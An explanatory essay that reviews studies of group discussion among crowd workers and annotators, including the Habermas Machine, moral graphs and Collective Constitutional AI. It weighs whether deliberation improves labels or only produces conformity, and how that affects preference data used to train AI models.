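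The usual remedy for mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority answer, but this fails when most of them misunderstand the rules. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (*MicroTalk*, 2016) had online workers answer a question, explain their answer, and then read another worker's argument for the opposite answer before deciding whether to switch. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. But their first answers were already right 66% of the time, perhaps because they knew they would have to explain them, so reading the opposing argument added only about five points.

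In an early prototype, bad arguments led almost as many workers away from right answers as good arguments led away from wrong ones. The researchers then wrote some arguments themselves. Workers changed their answer 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but about the same share of changes were toward the right answer.

The full system kept only workers who wrote complex explanations, and it reached 84% accuracy, while a simple majority vote stayed at 58% no matter how many workers voted. But the right answer to all 20 test sentences was "yes", so anything that made workers more willing to say yes would have looked like better reasoning.

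*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the printed argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On mostly the same sentences, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the printed argument. A word puzzle gave a cleaner result because it had many possible answers, and accuracy on it rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. In one practice question, workers had to choose which of "business", "card" or "knot" went with "suit" or "tie" but not with "corporation" or "speed". The answer was "card", because business goes with corporation and a knot is a unit of speed.

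Only 12 people did the puzzles, and each had about six discussions, so one person's insight could spread through most of the sample. Still, the size of the gain is what we would expect from Laughlin's conditions. The researchers made sure each puzzle had one best answer, and a worker could explain that answer in a sentence.

### When discussion leaves raters divided

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied the same kind of place sentences alongside product reviews that might be sarcastic. They recruited 316 people for the discussions and put them in groups of three, each with exactly one dissenter, though some groups lost a member. After two rounds of written discussion, each person chose again without seeing the others' new answers. They could pick either label or a third option, "irresolvable".

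Groups were less likely to agree when members gave certain reasons for their disagreement. A group that otherwise had a 50% chance of settling on one label had an estimated chance of about 10% if every member called the case subjective, and about 19% if they all blamed a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. Workers said discussion helped when someone pointed out an overlooked detail, gave an example or clarified the rules.

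These reasons are not a reliable way to sort disagreements in advance, because members gave them after talking. A group might have called a case subjective to explain why it had failed to agree. The type of task predicted agreement less well than one might expect. Groups were slightly more likely to agree about sarcasm than about places, although chance could explain the difference.

Accuracy on the place sentences improved after discussion, but not when people only looked at the sentences again, with or without learning how others had voted. This is some evidence that the discussion mattered, but the two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. The accuracy score also excluded "irresolvable" answers, so it could have risen partly because unsure people stopped giving a label.

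Schaekermann and colleagues also tested for majority pressure. In groups that began split two against one, the majority's label won about half the time, which they took as evidence that people had not blindly followed the majority. But the other half included groups that never agreed. If 50 of 100 groups had adopted the majority's label, 10 had adopted the dissenter's and 40 had stayed divided, the majority would have won five times as often as the dissenter, and the groups would still have passed the test.

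### Agreeing on what "toxic" means

Judging whether language is toxic or hateful is closer to the sarcasm task. Researchers who build datasets of such language seldom have raters discuss their judgments. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counted 48 that settled disagreements by majority vote and eight that settled them in meetings.

Where raters do talk, agreement can rise sharply. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers labelled 300 sentences from reviews of scientific papers and then discussed their differences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.60 to 0.92. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

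κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Assuming they would agree half the time by chance, the raters went from agreeing on 240 sentences to 288. They did this by adopting a rule that a word is assertive, not toxic, if removing it would weaken the criticism and it fits none of the listed kinds of emotive comment.

The researchers acknowledge that someone else could draw that line elsewhere. A trial round also included a third annotator, and the team continued with the two who agreed most. So the 0.92 shows that two people can apply their rule consistently, but not whether the reviewers' targets would accept it.

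Discussion can also change the categories. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators at first favoured separate labels for anti-autistic speech and for ableist speech in general. They often disagreed about which label applied, since some slurs target several groups. After group discussions they proposed simpler labels, which removes the disagreement without anyone having been wrong.

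Whether the lost disagreement matters depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants a filter to apply one policy needs raters to agree on what the policy says, while one who wants to know how different people react to a comment needs to keep their differences. *ToxiREX* (2026) describes a useful middle step, in which annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, different answers that were both correct, differences of perspective, and cases that fitted none of these. But they could see each other's answers while doing this, so some may have called their own answer an error just because they were outnumbered.

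### The Habermas Machine

Some procedures ask members of the public for their views on a question and try to turn these into something the whole group can accept. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, does this with an AI mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, but a developer could equally use it to ask how an AI system should behave. Its users never talk to each other:

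1. Typically five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. People rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system writes and ranks new statements using those criticisms, and people vote again.

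Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also rated their own position on each issue before and after the session. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the two sides, rose by about eight percentage points on average. This modest change means that about four people in 100 moved from the smaller side to the larger one. In 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed.

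Groups started out divided in about 77% of rounds, but not in the rest. The machine also cannot supply arguments that everyone has missed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine gives participants no information and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

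### Is the agreement just conformity?

People may drift towards whatever the group seems to think. Larger sides grew more often than smaller ones, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%. The designers have several replies to this concern.

People write and vote in private, so nobody has to disagree with a colleague face to face. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, so seeing others' opinions was not enough to produce it.

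This last result is good evidence against the simplest kind of conformity, in which people adopt the others' positions once they learn them. But a well-written compromise might attract people because it sounds reasonable and appears to have the group's support, whether or not it contains a better argument. Human mediators seemed to produce similar convergence when their statement won, which suggests that the convergence depends more on the mediation than on the AI.

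Tessler and colleagues also checked whether people moved towards the majority more when the group's statements leaned that way, and found no clear link. Minorities made up 29% of these groups on average and had the same weight in the first statements, measured by how close each text was to the two sides. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 36%.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the designers also reply that common ground can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Someone may endorse such a statement as a fair account of the discussion without holding every view in it. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it makes them awkward as preference data, because a developer who sees that 90% of a group endorsed a statement cannot tell how many hold the view it expresses.

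*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. The designers also worry that rewarding endorsement in large groups could lead to short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of 10, then merging the tables' statements in stages. But if every table's statement left out the same minority of two in 10, the views of 200 people would be lost at the first stage.

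The machine's most striking results come from an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Every group used the machine, and none heard expert testimony. Tessler and colleagues found no clear sign that groups moved more when the machine's statements leaned further in one direction. But that test compares groups with each other, so it would miss a slant that all the statements shared.

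### Judging which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people about values instead of policies. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and asked them what an AI should say in a difficult case, such as when a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person about what they would attend to and condensed the answers into a "values card". One card might be about helping her make her own choice, and another about finding an older person she trusts.

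Participants then compared other people's values. One value counted as wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learned to choose by it no longer needed the old one, because the new value made clear what really mattered or balanced the old one with something else. Each participant read three AI-written stories about someone moving from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

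The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method that passes support along the arrows. If people think B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, some of A's support ends up with C. One value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top under PageRank, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. They interpret its rise as a sign that the method recognises expertise, but the result supports that interpretation only if we already think her experience made her a better judge.

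Participants never met, so they could not give in to each other. About 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as wisest. However, the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and nobody in the story argued that the person had been wiser before. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases.

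Reversing the stories would be a simple check. Suppose 70% of people say that someone who moved from value A to value B became wiser. If 65% of a similar sample say the same about a move from B to A, people are mostly responding to the stories rather than to the values. If only 20% do, people probably think B is wiser.

The graph preserves only some of the disagreement. All 85 values remain, and anyone can trace a winning value back to the people who proposed it. But an arrow does not show whether 51% or 95% agreed, and the researchers left out the roughly 4% of conflicts they could not resolve. They say an AI system could use its own discretion there, which would leave the model to settle the questions that divided people most.

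### Votes without discussion, and public forums

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows what a developer gets without any discussion. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. They divided the voters into two groups by how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They then trained a model on the highest-scoring statements, those above 0.723.

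Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates favours statements that both groups support. A statement with 86% agreement in each group scores 0.74 and is included. One with 95% agreement in one group and 75% in the other scores 0.71 and is excluded, although its average support is almost the same.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that mostly disagrees. But the score does little to protect minorities scattered across both groups. If blind users made up 10% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would score 0.81 and go into the constitution.

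People who vote without discussion face little social pressure and no persuasive speaker, but they also have no chance to learn that a statement is confused. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that voters approved vague principles, such as that an AI should always do the right thing, which people can support even if they disagree about what is right.

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded 10 teams to develop ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They concluded that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

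A deliberative poll on AI behaviour would supply much of what these methods lack, including balanced briefings and experts who disagree. Such polls may be getting cheaper to run. In a study of Stanford's online platform, cited by the Habermas Machine's designers, participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators. But a company that sponsors a poll has an interest in the answers, so it should not write the briefing or choose the questions alone.

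| | Do people start out mixed? | Do arguments from all sides enter? | Private answers before and after? | Does disagreement survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaekermann's rater groups | Yes, by design | Both labels have a defender | Yes | Yes, as separate labels or "irresolvable" |
| Habermas Machine | Usually | Only those that members write | Yes | In the ratings, and sometimes in the statement |
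| Moral graph | Yes, across the sample | No, each story argues one way | Values before, but not again after | Partly |
| Deliberative poll | Yes, if the sample is random | Yes, if the briefing is balanced | Yes | Yes, as individual ratings |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Yes, across the sample | No arguments | One set of votes | In the votes, but not in the constitution |

### From 60 to 80

Even with private answers from before and after a discussion, we may not be able to tell why people changed their minds. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to a woman who asks whether to report a colleague for drinking at work. At first, 60 prefer reply A. They then discuss the replies in 20 groups of five and choose again. Now 80 prefer A, with 28 people having switched from B to A and eight from A to B.

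Perhaps they are judging better because someone in most groups notices that Reply B doesn't account for the woman's remark that her colleague drives a forklift truck, and the others agree that this matters.

Or perhaps nobody says anything useful and everyone adopts the majority view in their group. This produces exactly the same totals if the groups start out like this:

| Number of groups | Each group at the start | Prefer A before | Prefer A after |
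|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 for A, 2 for B | 36 | 60 |
| 4 | 4 for A, 1 for B | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 for A, 3 for B | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | | 60 | 80 |

A third possibility is that all the groups read an AI summary with five points for A and one for B. They weigh these points sensibly, but a summary with more points for B would have moved them towards B.

If the organiser recorded who was in which group, she can first check whether the 20 people who still prefer B were all in the four groups that began with a B majority, as they would be under pure majority pressure. Four groups are too few to be conclusive, but she can form more groups with a B majority next time. With the same 60 supporters of A and 40 of B, she could make 10 groups with two for A and three for B, and 10 with four for A and one for B. Majority pressure would then leave A with 50 supporters, whereas A should still end up with about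 80 if the forklift or the summary was responsible.

She could separate those two by giving some groups an equally full case for B, written by people who really prefer it, and showing others a version of reply B that mentions the forklift. The table shows what should happen if the groups start with the same split as before.

| | Fuller case for B | Reply B mentions the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Better judgment | Still move to A | Stop moving to A |
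| Majority pressure | Follow the majority | Follow the majority |
| One-sided arguments | Stop moving to A | Still move to A |

Real groups would probably show some of each. She would also need more than 20 groups, because people who talk to each other don't give independent answers. If every group ends up unanimous, the margin of error on the 80% is about 18 percentage points, compared with 8 for 100 people answering separately.

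The difference matters for training. Many systems that learn from preferences use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the share *p* of people who choose a reply into a gap between the two replies' scores:

gap = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The gap is 0.41 at 60% and 1.39 at 80%, so discussion has more than tripled the apparent strength of the preference for A. If the raters noticed the forklift, the larger gap reflects something they had missed. If they only followed their groups, their first answers were the better record of what they thought, and a developer who kept only the second set can't recover the first.
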